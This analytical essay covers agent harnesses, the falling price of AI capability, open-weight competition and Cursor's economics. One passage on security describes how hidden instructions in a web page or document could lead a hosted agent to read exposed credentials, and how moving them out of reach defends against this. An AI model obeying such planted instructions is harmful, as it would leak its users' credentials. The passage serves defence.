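The to-do list became unnecessary, and it also made newer models worse at changing course. Long instructions can do similar harm. In advice for GPT-5.6 that Willison quotes, OpenAI reports that leaner instructions raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut token use by 41–66% in a sample of internal coding tests. Older Claude models still receive Claude Code's full instructions, so Anthropic now has to maintain different versions for different models.

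### The case that models absorb their harnesses

McAteer argues that training keeps building the harness's functions into models' weights, and that engineers then delete the parts of the harness that have become redundant. For example, ReAct, a technique from 2022, used a prompt to get models to alternate between reasoning, acting and observing the result. Developers now train models to work that way.

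A model can absorb parts of a harness through RL inside that harness. If agents that run the tests before finishing succeed more often, the model will learn to run them without being told to. Guo and colleagues call this internalisation, and list planning, tool use, verification and recovery among the behaviours that developers increasingly train into models.

Training can also make a model dependent on the harness it was trained in. Liu and Han cite a finding that models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points in another, while base models varied far less. So the training that makes parts of a harness redundant can also make it harder to switch to a different one.

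People who expect harnesses to fade often cite "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton. Sutton argued that general methods that exploit more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge of a problem. For example, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on large-scale search instead of the chess understanding that researchers had spent years encoding. *The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory* (Zmiev, 2026) applies this argument to agents. Zmiev expects the workflows people design around frontier models to lose to the next model in the same way, but exempts small models, which still need many of these workflows.

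The analogy fits sprints and to-do lists, which encode someone's view of how to organise work, but it fits harnesses as a whole less well. Sutton favoured search and learning, and a harness that lets a model run a program, detect what fails and try again is a kind of search. The lesson is therefore a reason to expect harnesses to be simple and general, but not a reason to expect them to disappear.

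Results from minimal harnesses fit that reading. In late 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% of SWE-bench Verified, the best score at the time, with only a command line and a file editor. For current models, the best evidence is Liu and Han's finding that mini-SWE-agent and Claude Code nearly tied. Zmiev also reports that mini-SWE-agent matched or beat Claude Code and Codex on another coding test, DeepSWE, but gives no figures.

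Vercel, a web-hosting company, supplied a popular example when it removed most of the tools from d0, an internal agent that answers employees' questions by querying the company's data. According to ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025), Vercel replaced 18 specialised tools with a single one that runs commands, and let Claude Opus 4.5 browse the files that define the company's data. The success rate rose from 80% to 100%, and the agent ran 3.5 times as fast, with 37% fewer tokens and 42% fewer steps. (Accounts of the tool count differ. Zhang and colleagues put it at 15 before and 2 after.)

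The test had only five questions, so the higher success rate reflects one more correct answer, which could easily be chance. The reduced maintenance may matter more, since Qu, in *We Removed 80% of Our Agent's Tools*, describes the old agent as fragile, slow and in constant need of attention. Vercel also kept a good deal outside the model, including existing files that explained its data and, by its own account, read-only access to the data warehouse. A follow-up test with the evaluation company Braintrust, *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, found that writing database queries directly was still faster and used fewer tokens for well-structured data, while the command line was better for exploring files and checking results.

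### Feedback from outside the model

Zhang and colleagues, whose own experiment found that the harness had a large effect, reject the absorption argument. They point out that harnesses have grown more complex as models have improved, and that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code instead of just removing them. More fundamentally, they argue that a better model can't make up for missing feedback. If a command fails and the harness doesn't report it, even a perfect model can't respond.

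*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes such a case. A Kimi model started the image editor GIMP in a way that left it waiting indefinitely for input. In a harness named openJiuwen, the command timed out after 300 seconds, which alerted the model to the problem. The model then diagnosed it and completed the task. Pi set no time limit, so the model got nothing back and the run failed at the deadline. The successful run was partly lucky, because the stuck command had already written its output. But in a broader comparison of ten pairs of runs, the model initiated 180 of 192 responses to signs of failure.

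That supports Zhang and colleagues on feedback but not on recovery, which they also treat as a property of the harness. The need for feedback also doesn't mean that harnesses must keep growing, since a time limit takes only a few lines of code. Their May 2026 claim about complexity has held up only in part. By July, Anthropic had simplified how Claude Code guides a single agent by shortening its instructions and removing its search tools. But it had also added complexity for supervising many agents, including automatic permission checks and support for teams of people and agents.

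### Which parts are likely to last

The parts of a harness that compensate for a model's weakness, such as the resets, the sprints and the to-do list, become obsolete soonest. New ones tend to replace them, as Osmani argued. Rajasekaran's evaluator stopped being useful for some jobs but remained useful for more ambitious ones. Rajasekaran concludes that the space of worthwhile harness designs "doesn't shrink as models improve" but moves. Anybody who maintains a harness therefore has to keep rebuilding it, and any advantage from compensating parts may last only until the next model.

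Parts that connect models to the outside world should last much longer. A model's weights can't contain a file somebody changed this morning, or a company's permission to delete a customer's records. The connection may become simpler, as it did when the command line replaced Claude Code's search tools, but some software still has to decide whether to allow each command and then run it.

Security has become harder as models improve. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* attributes this to agents that run longer, execute more code and use more systems. In Anthropic's first design for hosted agents, the code a model wrote ran in the same isolated environment as the credentials for outside services, so an attacker who hid instructions in a web page or document only had to get the model to read those credentials. Anthropic could have limited what each credential allowed, but that would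 have relied on a guess about what Claude couldn't do with limited credentials. Instead, it moved the credentials out of the model's reach, which protects them even as models get more capable.

Software that coordinates many agents can make them faster and more reliable, but its benefit to accuracy is less clear. Anthropic's hosted service keeps a permanent log of each job outside the harness, so if the harness crashes, a new one can resume the job. The service also lets one agent work in several computing environments, which became useful once models improved enough to manage them. Separating the harness from those environments cut the typical wait for a first response by about 60%. But on BrowseComp, a test of web research, letting Opus 4.6 create helper agents improved results by only 2.8% over the best single-agent runs.

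Fixed roles for those agents, such as planner and evaluator, may not last, because newer models can already write the instructions for a group of helper agents. Shared logs, and rules about what each agent may change, will probably last longer, because agents working on the same files need both, however capable they are.

### Do harness gains shrink with each generation?

If models take over what harnesses do, the choice of harness should matter less with each generation. Published scores on SWE-bench Verified seem to show this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the harness, a spread of 20 points. Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%, a spread of 4.4 points.

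High scores leave less room for improvement, so the share of failures that the better harness removed is a fairer measure than the raw spread in scores. That share fell from 30% to 16%, a drop of about half, while the raw spread fell by nearly four fifths. The second spread, of 4.4 points, also mixes two models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the harness. The first spread, of 20 points, may have the same problem, because Anthropic released two models named Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and the later one (which many people call 3.6) was considerably better at programming. If the lowest score came from the earlier model, much of the 20-point spread had nothing to do with harnesses.

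The gap widens again on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test, where Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to Zhang and colleagues. That 9.5-point difference is more than twice the spread on the easier test, but it is a similar share of the standard harness's failures, at 18%.

Yao and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, though they compare ten models of differing strength, not successive generations. The stronger models varied less between harnesses in how often they earned at least 80% of the marks on a task (rank correlation −0.73), but not in how often they earned full marks (+0.16). A strong model can apparently do most of a job in almost any harness, but the harness still affects whether it completes every detail.

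Some parts of a harness become more valuable as models improve. Anthropic ran three models on BrowseComp with the same compaction set-up. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however much compaction the harness allowed, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Compaction relies on summaries written by the model, so a better model benefits more from it. Opus 4.6 also improved from 45.3% to 61.6% when the harness let it write code to filter tool results before reading them.

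Anthropic saw the same thing when it gave models a folder for notes while they played Pokémon. After 14,000 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillars, and was still in the second town. Opus 4.6 had written 10 organised files, including lessons from its own mistakes, and had won three gym badges. As models improve, the gains that fade are mostly those from telling a model how to work, while gains from giving it more room, information or freedom can grow.

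### Harnesses written by models

Researchers have begun to let models design harnesses. One system, Meta-Harness, uses training tasks to search for better harness code and deploys the best version it finds. Another, Agentic Harness Engineering, repeatedly revises a coding agent's harness. Zhang and colleagues report that it raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. That is a gain of 7.3 points, or six or seven tasks, although they describe it as double-digit.

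*HARNESS²* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026; not the Xu of *AUTOLAB*) describes a method for revising the harness for every task. Claude Opus 4.8 edits the harness, and either Gemini 3.5 Flash or GLM-5, with its weights unchanged, is the agent that does the task. The agent first attempts the task in an ordinary harness. The editor studies the attempt and writes two modified harnesses, one to fix general faults such as poor planning and one to suit the particular field. The agent tries the task in each, the editor combines the changes that seemed to help, and the agent makes a final attempt. The editor never sees the correct answer, so it has to judge from the agent's behaviour. It also saves lessons for later tasks.

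This procedure raised scores by up to 11.5 points on a test of office work, 4.5 points on professional jobs and 11.8 points on legal work. Part of the gain probably comes from extra inference compute, since the agent makes four attempts at each task and the ordinary harness makes only one. A larger version that makes 20 attempts and picks the best result raised scores by up to another 6.7 points. The editor may also pass on some of its own ability by writing task-specific instructions for the weaker model. But Xu and colleagues found gains even when the same model did both the editing and the tasks, so a stronger editor isn't essential.

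Automated design makes progress in harnesses depend on progress in models, because a model better at diagnosing failures can write a better harness. Claude Code is also moving toward automated design. By July 2026, an agent built on Claude was producing 65% of the code changes that its product engineers merged. If models stopped improving, the existing ones could still refine harnesses for some time, but nobody could count on having a better model for that work every few months.

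## Open-weight models and the falling price of a given capability

A model can lose its advantage within months as rivals catch up, almost as quickly as a harness can lose its advantage to the next model. Some rivals publish their models' weights, so any company with enough chips can sell access to those models without having paid to train them. This is the main reason to expect models to become a commodity.

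### From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI was charging $60 for the preview version of o1. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), by an economist at Italy's central bank, reports that Nvidia's shares fell 17% between 24 and 27 January, a few days after the release, and attributes the fall partly to DeepSeek's cost claims. The company put the training of the underlying model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments, and another account put the compute for R1's reinforcement learning at about $294,000. A widely cited estimate for GPT-4 is $79 million. Investors reasoned that AI companies would need far fewer chips if a leading model could cost so little, but the companies bought more. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion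 in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later, as cheaper tokens led people to use many more of them.

The market also fell when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, but different companies suffered. The S&P 500 lost 1.5% on both occasions. This time Nvidia lost only 4.6%, while two Chinese developers of rival open-weight models, Zhipu and MiniMax, lost 35% and 17%. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but earn most of their money elsewhere, hardly moved. Taboga's explanation is that K3 was another supplier at roughly the going price. It cost $15 per million output tokens, half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. Running all the tests in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index cost 29% less with K3 than with Sol, but almost four times as much as with Grok 4.5, a closed model, so open weights do not guarantee the lowest price. (Both falls overlapped with companies' earnings reports, and the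 second with renewed escalation of a war between the United States and Iran, so neither is a clean measure of the effect of a release.)

Kimi K3.1 Pro followed on 23 October at $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, behind only Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53. No model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had come so close to the top. *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* (송, 2026) reports that Kimi cost $2.11 per task and Opus 5.5 cost 2.8 times as much, though Kimi was slower and wrote longer answers.

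### Why estimates of the gap differ

For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored at least as high and the release of the open model's weights. The gap was 130 days for R1, going back to the month OpenAI introduced o1, and 64 days for K3.1 Pro, going back to the release of Claude Fable 5.1. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. It grows by a day every day and shrinks only when a better open-weight model comes out, so two estimates can differ just because they were made on different dates.

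The estimates also differ because they use different tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its cybersecurity estimate on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index built from hacking tests. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, which *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several other estimates.

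| Tests | Open-weight models | Gap to closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |
| General capabilities index (Epoch AI) | Best models of January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photographs (Epoch AI) | Models up to September 2026 | about 7 months |

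*How far behind are open models?* compared nine public benchmarks with eight whose questions are secret, and found that open models lag by 4–6 months on the public ones and 8–10 months on the secret ones. The most likely reason for the difference is that developers can tune a model to a test they can see. If so, the three-month figure somewhat understates the lag, at least for work that doesn't resemble a benchmark.

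The gap may also be wider on long tasks. On short hacking exercises, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind, and notes that it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models.

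A single release can change the estimated lag considerably. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Intelligence Index to calculate that DeepSeek's V3 was nearly ten months behind when it came out in December 2024. Raschka estimates that R1, which DeepSeek built on V3 and released a month later, was little more than four months behind. Raschka chose an index designed for comparisons over time because the Intelligence Index changes its tests from one version to the next. Kimi K3, for example, scored 57 at its release in July and about 44 on the version in use by October.

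A lag of a given number of months also represents a larger gap in capability when the best models improve faster. On METR's tasks, time horizons double every 3.6 months. If open-weight models trailed by the same amount on those tasks, a model three months behind one with a 27-hour horizon would have a horizon of about 15 hours, and a model six and a half months behind would have one of about 8 hours. K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index at its launch in October, and by 4 December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

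### The price of old capability and the price of the best

Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). When OpenAI released o3-mini at the end of January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. An earlier study, *The Price of Progress* (2025), found a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year.

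The price of the best models has fallen much less. One of the most capable models on sale in January 2025, the o1 preview, cost $60 per million output tokens. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 cost $50. Over those 18 months the price of achieving a fixed science score fell about 725-fold, while the price of a token from a leading model fell by a sixth. A customer who wants the best model available may even pay more per task than before, since newer models can write far more tokens and take on bigger jobs. *The Price of Progress* also reports that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models.

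OpenAI's own products show both trends. Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of GPT-6 Astra, which was less than three months old, at about 15% of the cost per task. That fall of about 85% is steep even for a newly reached level of performance, for which Roodman and Bye give an average fall of 66% in a quarter.

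The cost of reaching a score falls at a rate of about 75-fold a year when a model first achieves it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology remove it. They also caution that benchmark costs are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. In the comments, Nils Lehr added that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall could come from a subsidy that will end. This objection is weaker for open-weight models sold by many independent hosts, because those hosts have little reason to keep selling below cost.

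The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) that open models threaten closed developers less than they seem to, because the leading companies keep cutting the price of any given level of performance themselves. Luna, the model in Epoch's example, is closed. But open-weight models are often much cheaper than closed ones of similar ability. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task with Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 with GLM-5.2. For Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the figures were $12.50 and $0.28. Even if closed companies stay competitive by cutting their prices, they give up some of their profit margin.

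### Why a short lead may not pay for training

Once a developer has trained a model, answering one more question adds only the cost of running it. If two companies sell models that customers regard as equally good, and both have spare chips, each can gain by undercutting the other as long as the price is above its own running cost. The price ends up near the running cost, and neither company recovers what it spent on training. Publishing weights makes this more likely, because a host that downloaded the model has no training cost to recover.

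A company with a better model can charge more, but only while its lead lasts. Suppose a model costs $600 million to train and, while it is clearly the best, earns $150 million a month more than it costs to run. When a rival matches it, that margin drops to zero.

| Length of lead | Margin earned | Training cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $450 million | $600 million | loss of $150 million |
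| 12 months | $1,800 million | $600 million | profit of $1,200 million |

The company breaks even if its lead lasts four months. If the lead lasts three months and the company replaces its model every time a rival catches up, it pays for four training runs a year and loses $600 million, even though it has the best model all year.

Either of two changes to the example could make the company profitable. Upgrades may cost less than new models. Moonshot did no new pretraining for K3.1 Pro, and if each upgrade cost $200 million instead of $600 million, the three-month leader would make $250 million every quarter. Customers may also stay after the company loses its lead. If they continued to bring in a margin of $20 million a month for another year, the extra $240 million would turn the original loss of $150 million into a profit of $90 million. The commodity argument therefore holds only if leads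 are short, new models remain expensive, and customers leave quickly.

The lead that matters here is the one over the nearest competitor, open or closed, and another closed developer may catch up before an open-weight one does. Two or three closed companies might avoid an all-out price war, but dozens of hosts selling the same weights probably can't. Those hosts sell the closest thing in AI to a pure commodity, yet their prices differ. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) compared companies serving identical models and found almost no correlation between price and accuracy (+0.05). More expensive hosts tended to be faster, with a correlation of −0.61 between price and delay. Customers were paying for speed, which depends on a host's chips and engineering.

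### Where the profit could go instead

When a product becomes cheap, its complements (the things people use with it) can become more valuable. The economist David Teece used this idea in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) to explain why inventors often earn little from their inventions. If others can copy an invention, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the factories, sales networks or other assets needed to make and sell it. The British company EMI, for example, pioneered the CT scanner but lost the market to American firms that already sold and serviced hospital equipment.

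Clayton Christensen and Michael Raynor made a similar argument about supply chains in *The Innovator's Solution* (2003). When the products at one stage become interchangeable and profits there disappear, profits tend to appear at a neighbouring stage whose products are not yet good enough. Makers of personal computers competed on price, while Intel and Microsoft prospered by supplying the processors and the operating system. In *Strategy Letter V* (2002), Joel Spolsky pointed out that companies can cause this shift deliberately. Demand for a product rises when the products used with it get cheaper, so a firm benefits from making those cheap. Nvidia, for example, gives away its Nemotron models and sells chips that can run them. OpenAI and Google have also released open-weight models while charging for their best ones.

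A model's main complements are the harness, access to customers, private data and compute. Taboga argues that users buy an assembled service and that much of its quality comes from the harness. But a complement has to be scarce to earn a profit, and in the harness experiments several products scored nearly the same, some of them free. A harness is more promising as a way to keep customers, because moving their conversation history, permissions and connections to other software is tedious. In the market's reaction to K3, companies with large existing businesses lost much less than specialist developers, which suggests that investors value such customer relationships.

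Private data is less valuable when it is easier to copy. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude, presumably for training. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that K3's training included such data. Taboga explains that copying has limits. A model that imitates another's successful runs doesn't learn how to recover from its own mistakes, so its errors compound over a long task. Companies can also hide their models' reasoning, which would be the most useful part to copy.

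Compute looks like the scarcest of the four for now. Moonshot had to suspend new subscriptions within days of K3's launch because it didn't have enough capacity to meet demand. Publishing the weights doesn't relieve a shortage of chips, and it leads more companies to bid for them. But establishing who keeps the profit requires company accounts such as Anthropic's, not just revenue and share prices.

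### Do buyers treat models as interchangeable?

Developers are losing interest in the most advanced models, according to The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers* (October 2026). On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose, the ten leading high-performance models' share of usage fell from 55% in early 2025 to 14% in the third quarter of 2026, according to 金融界's *科技巨头仍发前沿模型，但OpenRouter前十高性能模型调用量占比由55%降至14%* (2026). *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open-weight models handled 56% of tokens on Vercel's similar service in August 2026, their first majority there. The average price per token on Vercel fell by 23%.

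Closed models have lost share in a fast-growing market. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026 and 23% in July. But the number of tokens they handled each week rose from 4.6 trillion to 13.2 trillion. Much of the growth in cheap models must therefore have come from new uses rather than from customers leaving closed models.

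Token counts also overstate the importance of cheap models. In a study of mid-2025 that Taboga cites, closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens at an average price of $1.86 per million, while open models averaged $0.23. At those prices, closed models accounted for about 97% of spending. If both averages had stayed the same, closed models' 23% share of tokens in July 2026 would still have brought in about 70% of the money. Prices have changed since then, so the 70% figure only illustrates how closed models could lose most of the traffic and still keep most of the revenue. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily.

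Some American companies have switched to Chinese open-weight models. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that startups and large companies were adopting these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and performed well, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor as examples. The chairs see the trend as a security risk and want to bar such models from federal contract work. They also warned that removing the models later would take years. If they are right, models are easier to adopt than to replace, whereas buyers of a commodity can easily switch suppliers.

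*Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that most traffic on Vercel's service goes to models less than two months old, and that a model's "half-life" is about six weeks. This seems to contradict The Information, but both reports can be right because new models need not be expensive. According to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, its three most-used models in early December were recent low-cost ones from DeepSeek and Zhipu, with Claude Opus 5.5 in fourth place. Developers seem eager for new models but unwilling to pay the highest price for every task.

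The same is true among Anthropic's customers. Willison's *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (2026) gives figures from Ramp, which issues company credit cards. In July 2026, Fable 5, then Anthropic's most expensive public model, accounted for 8% of spending on the company's models, while the cheaper Opus 4.8 accounted for 28%. Many customers evidently found Opus 4.8 good enough, though they were still paying Anthropic. Opus 5 came out on 24 July and accounted for 3.5% of that month's spending in about eight days. At the same rate, it would have accounted for around 14% over a full month.

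Ordinary subscribers are less likely than developers to switch providers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked 69 people who paid for ChatGPT what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 44% said they would keep their plan, 20% would move to a competitor, and the rest would downgrade or give up AI tools. The survey was small and the price rise hypothetical, but far more people should have chosen to move if they considered the rival products interchangeable.

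OpenRouter's own study of 100 trillion tokens, *State of AI* (2026), concluded that models were "not yet a commodity". Overall usage responded only weakly to price, because businesses would pay for quality in critical work, while hobbyists and developers of routine software chose the cheapest adequate model. The study came out in January, before the steepest fall in closed models' share, so it may understate how readily developers switch today. But its distinction between critical and routine work still makes sense.

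A small difference in quality can justify a large difference in price when tasks are long. Suppose a 20-step job costs $1 with McAteer's agent that is 95% reliable at each step and $10 with the one that is 99% reliable, and a person charges $100 to repair a failure. The cheaper agent fails 64% of the time, so the average job costs $65 including repairs. The better one fails 18% of the time, so the average is $28. For a one-step job with all these prices divided by 20, the average is 30 cents with the cheaper agent and 55 cents with the better one. The same customer should therefore buy the better agent for the long job and the cheaper one for the short job.

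The newsletter Interconnects says that open models cut the cost of tasks once they can do them, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. The closed companies' premium therefore depends on continued progress. If the best models stopped improving, open-weight models would catch up within months on general benchmarks and soon afterwards on most of the rest, creating the commodity market that some people think already exists.

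## Cursor, a harness maker that buys its models

Companies that build products on closed models pay the premium that the models' developers charge. The best-known of these companies is the maker of Cursor, a program for writing software with AI. Michael Truell and three fellow students from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded the company, Anysphere, in 2022 and launched Cursor in March 2023. They adapted Microsoft's free code editor and bought their most capable models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. If profit is moving to independent harness makers, it should be visible at Cursor.

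### Fast growth at a loss

The table gives annualised revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

| Date | Annualised revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $100 million | about $2.6 billion |
| June 2025 | $500 million | $9.9 billion |
| November 2025 | $1 billion | $29.3 billion |
| February 2026 | about $2 billion | – |
| Spring 2026 | $2.7 billion | $60 billion (SpaceX's option to buy) |
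| Summer 2026 | about $4 billion | $60 billion (completed sale) |

The 2025 figures match those the company announced when it raised money. The next two revenue figures come from 鲍's *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a Chinese account of the company's rise, and the last comes from *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies.

Sacra also puts Cursor's gross margin at about −20%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying the direct costs of the service, which for Cursor are mostly models and computing. At −20%, the company spends $1.20 on these costs for each dollar of revenue. On $4 billion of revenue, it would lose $800 million a year before paying for research or marketing. Neither the revenue nor the margin figure is audited, and the margin may have changed as Cursor moved work to its own models.

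A large part of the money went to suppliers. Cursor was one of OpenAI's five biggest customers at the start of 2026, and OpenAI expected more than $1 billion a year from it, according to a WIRED report summarised by Simplify, a jobs site. 鲍 relays an employee's claim that Cursor once provided 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue, which looks too high. When Cursor's annualised revenue was $100 million, Anthropic's was about $1 billion. Even if Cursor had spent $1.20 on Claude for every dollar it took in, it would have provided only 12% of Anthropic's revenue. The employee may have meant only part of Anthropic's business.

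### How a $20 subscription loses money

A subscriber pays Cursor a fixed sum each month. For each request, Cursor's harness selects the relevant code and sends it to a model, and Cursor pays the model's supplier for every token the model reads or writes. Cursor's costs therefore rise with every request, while its revenue from the subscriber stays the same.

Until June 2025, Cursor's standard plan cost $20 a month and included 500 fast requests. According to Simplify, $20 at Anthropic's list prices paid for roughly 225 requests to Claude Sonnet 4, or 8.9 cents each.

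| Requests in a month | Cost of the model | Cursor's result on $20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $8.89 | $11.11 profit |
| 225 | $20.00 | nothing |
| 500 | $44.44 | $24.44 loss |

One subscriber who uses the full allowance cancels the profit from two who make 100 requests each. Agents made this worse because a single request could set off many queries. A request that sets off 25 queries averaging 40,000 tokens sends a million tokens, which cost $3 with Sonnet 4. Even if the discount for re-sent text saved 80%, the request would cost 60 cents, nearly seven times the average.

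On 16 June 2025 Cursor replaced the request limit with an allowance of $20 of model use at list prices. This capped the loss on each subscriber, but Cursor earned almost nothing from anyone who used the whole allowance, unless it could buy tokens at a discount. Some customers ran out after a few prompts and then received unexpected charges. Truell apologised for communicating the change badly, and the company offered to refund these charges for usage up to 4 July. If Sacra's estimate is right, the new pricing still had not made the business profitable a year later.

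A good harness can lower these costs. *Aftermarket Harnesses* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that input makes up 86–98% of the tokens passing through OpenRouter, and cites a study in which careful reuse of repeated text cut costs by 41–80%. Output tokens cost about five times as much as input tokens, so input accounts for 55–91% of the bill before any discounts, not the 86–98% Tunguz gives. A harness can still save plenty, but Anthropic can use the same techniques in Claude Code, so they don't give Cursor a lasting cost advantage.

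### Suppliers that sell the same product

Cursor faces what competition lawyers call a margin squeeze. The price it pays for a model includes its supplier's profit, while the supplier can price its own harness to cover only the cost of running the model. Suppose a programmer uses tokens each month that have a list price of $200 and cost Anthropic $80 to supply. Anthropic could sell that programmer a $100 monthly subscription and make $20, but Cursor would lose $100 at the same price.

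According to 鲍, Anthropic executives had privately assured Cursor's managers that Claude Code was more of a research project than a major commercial product. By February 2026, Claude Code's annualised revenue was $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than Cursor's, and developers were saying on social media that they had cancelled Cursor and switched.

Some independent harnesses avoided list prices by letting users sign in with their own Claude subscriptions. In January 2026 Anthropic began blocking this in harnesses such as OpenCode. In April it stopped subscriptions from covering use in OpenClaw and similar products, so customers had to pay for that use separately. Cherny said Anthropic had not designed its subscriptions for the way people used those tools. Anthropic had the same cost problem Cursor had with heavy subscribers, since an agent that runs all day can use far more than a flat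 fee covers. But the restrictions also left Anthropic's own harness as the main way to use Claude intensively at a flat price. Independent harnesses could still buy tokens through the API.

Suppliers can also refuse to sell. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of its direct supply of Claude to Windsurf, another coding tool, while OpenAI was negotiating to buy Windsurf. Cursor's managers had reason to worry that they could lose access to a supplier's models too.

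### Composer

Cursor responded by generating more of its tokens with its own models. It had released a first coding model, Composer, in October 2025. On 5 January 2026 Truell called a meeting that employees described as urgent, told them that Cursor had to build its own models, and cancelled all non-essential meetings. Cursor built later versions of Composer on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi model, so it did not have to pay for pretraining.

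Cursor says that it did more than 85% of the work on Composer 2.5, released in May. That figure measures effort, and Kimi could account for a much larger share of the model's ability, since RL depends on the pretrained model it starts from. For Cursor's finances, the cost of each answer matters more than where the ability came from. One of its engineers told reporters that developers liked Composer because it was cheap and fast, at a time when AI bills were straining their budgets.

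Cursor also kept offering models from several companies, with an automatic setting that chose one for the user. It could therefore send routine work to Composer and pay for a frontier model only when a job needed one. If purchased models cost Cursor $1.20 per dollar of revenue and Composer did the same work for a fifth as much, moving 21% of the work to Composer would bring the gross margin up to zero, and moving half would bring it to 28%. This calculation assumes that subscribers keep paying the same amount and leaves out the cost of training Composer. A stronger Composer would need far more chips than Cursor had, and 鲍 reports that the company was having trouble raising money.

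### The sale to SpaceX

SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI earlier in 2026, had chips but lagged in coding. In April it obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. If it didn't buy, it would pay $10 billion for the companies' joint work, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race* (2026). In June SpaceX announced that it would buy Cursor. *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the deal closed on 14 August and made Cursor's maker, Anysphere, a wholly owned subsidiary.

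In its notice to customers that day, Cursor (2026) said the main benefit was access to computing, which would let it build models that were stronger and cheaper to run. SpaceX gained a large record of how programmers edit code and which suggestions they accept. Musk had already said that Grok improved considerably after training on Cursor's data. The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor* reports that Musk told staff on the day of the closing that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors.

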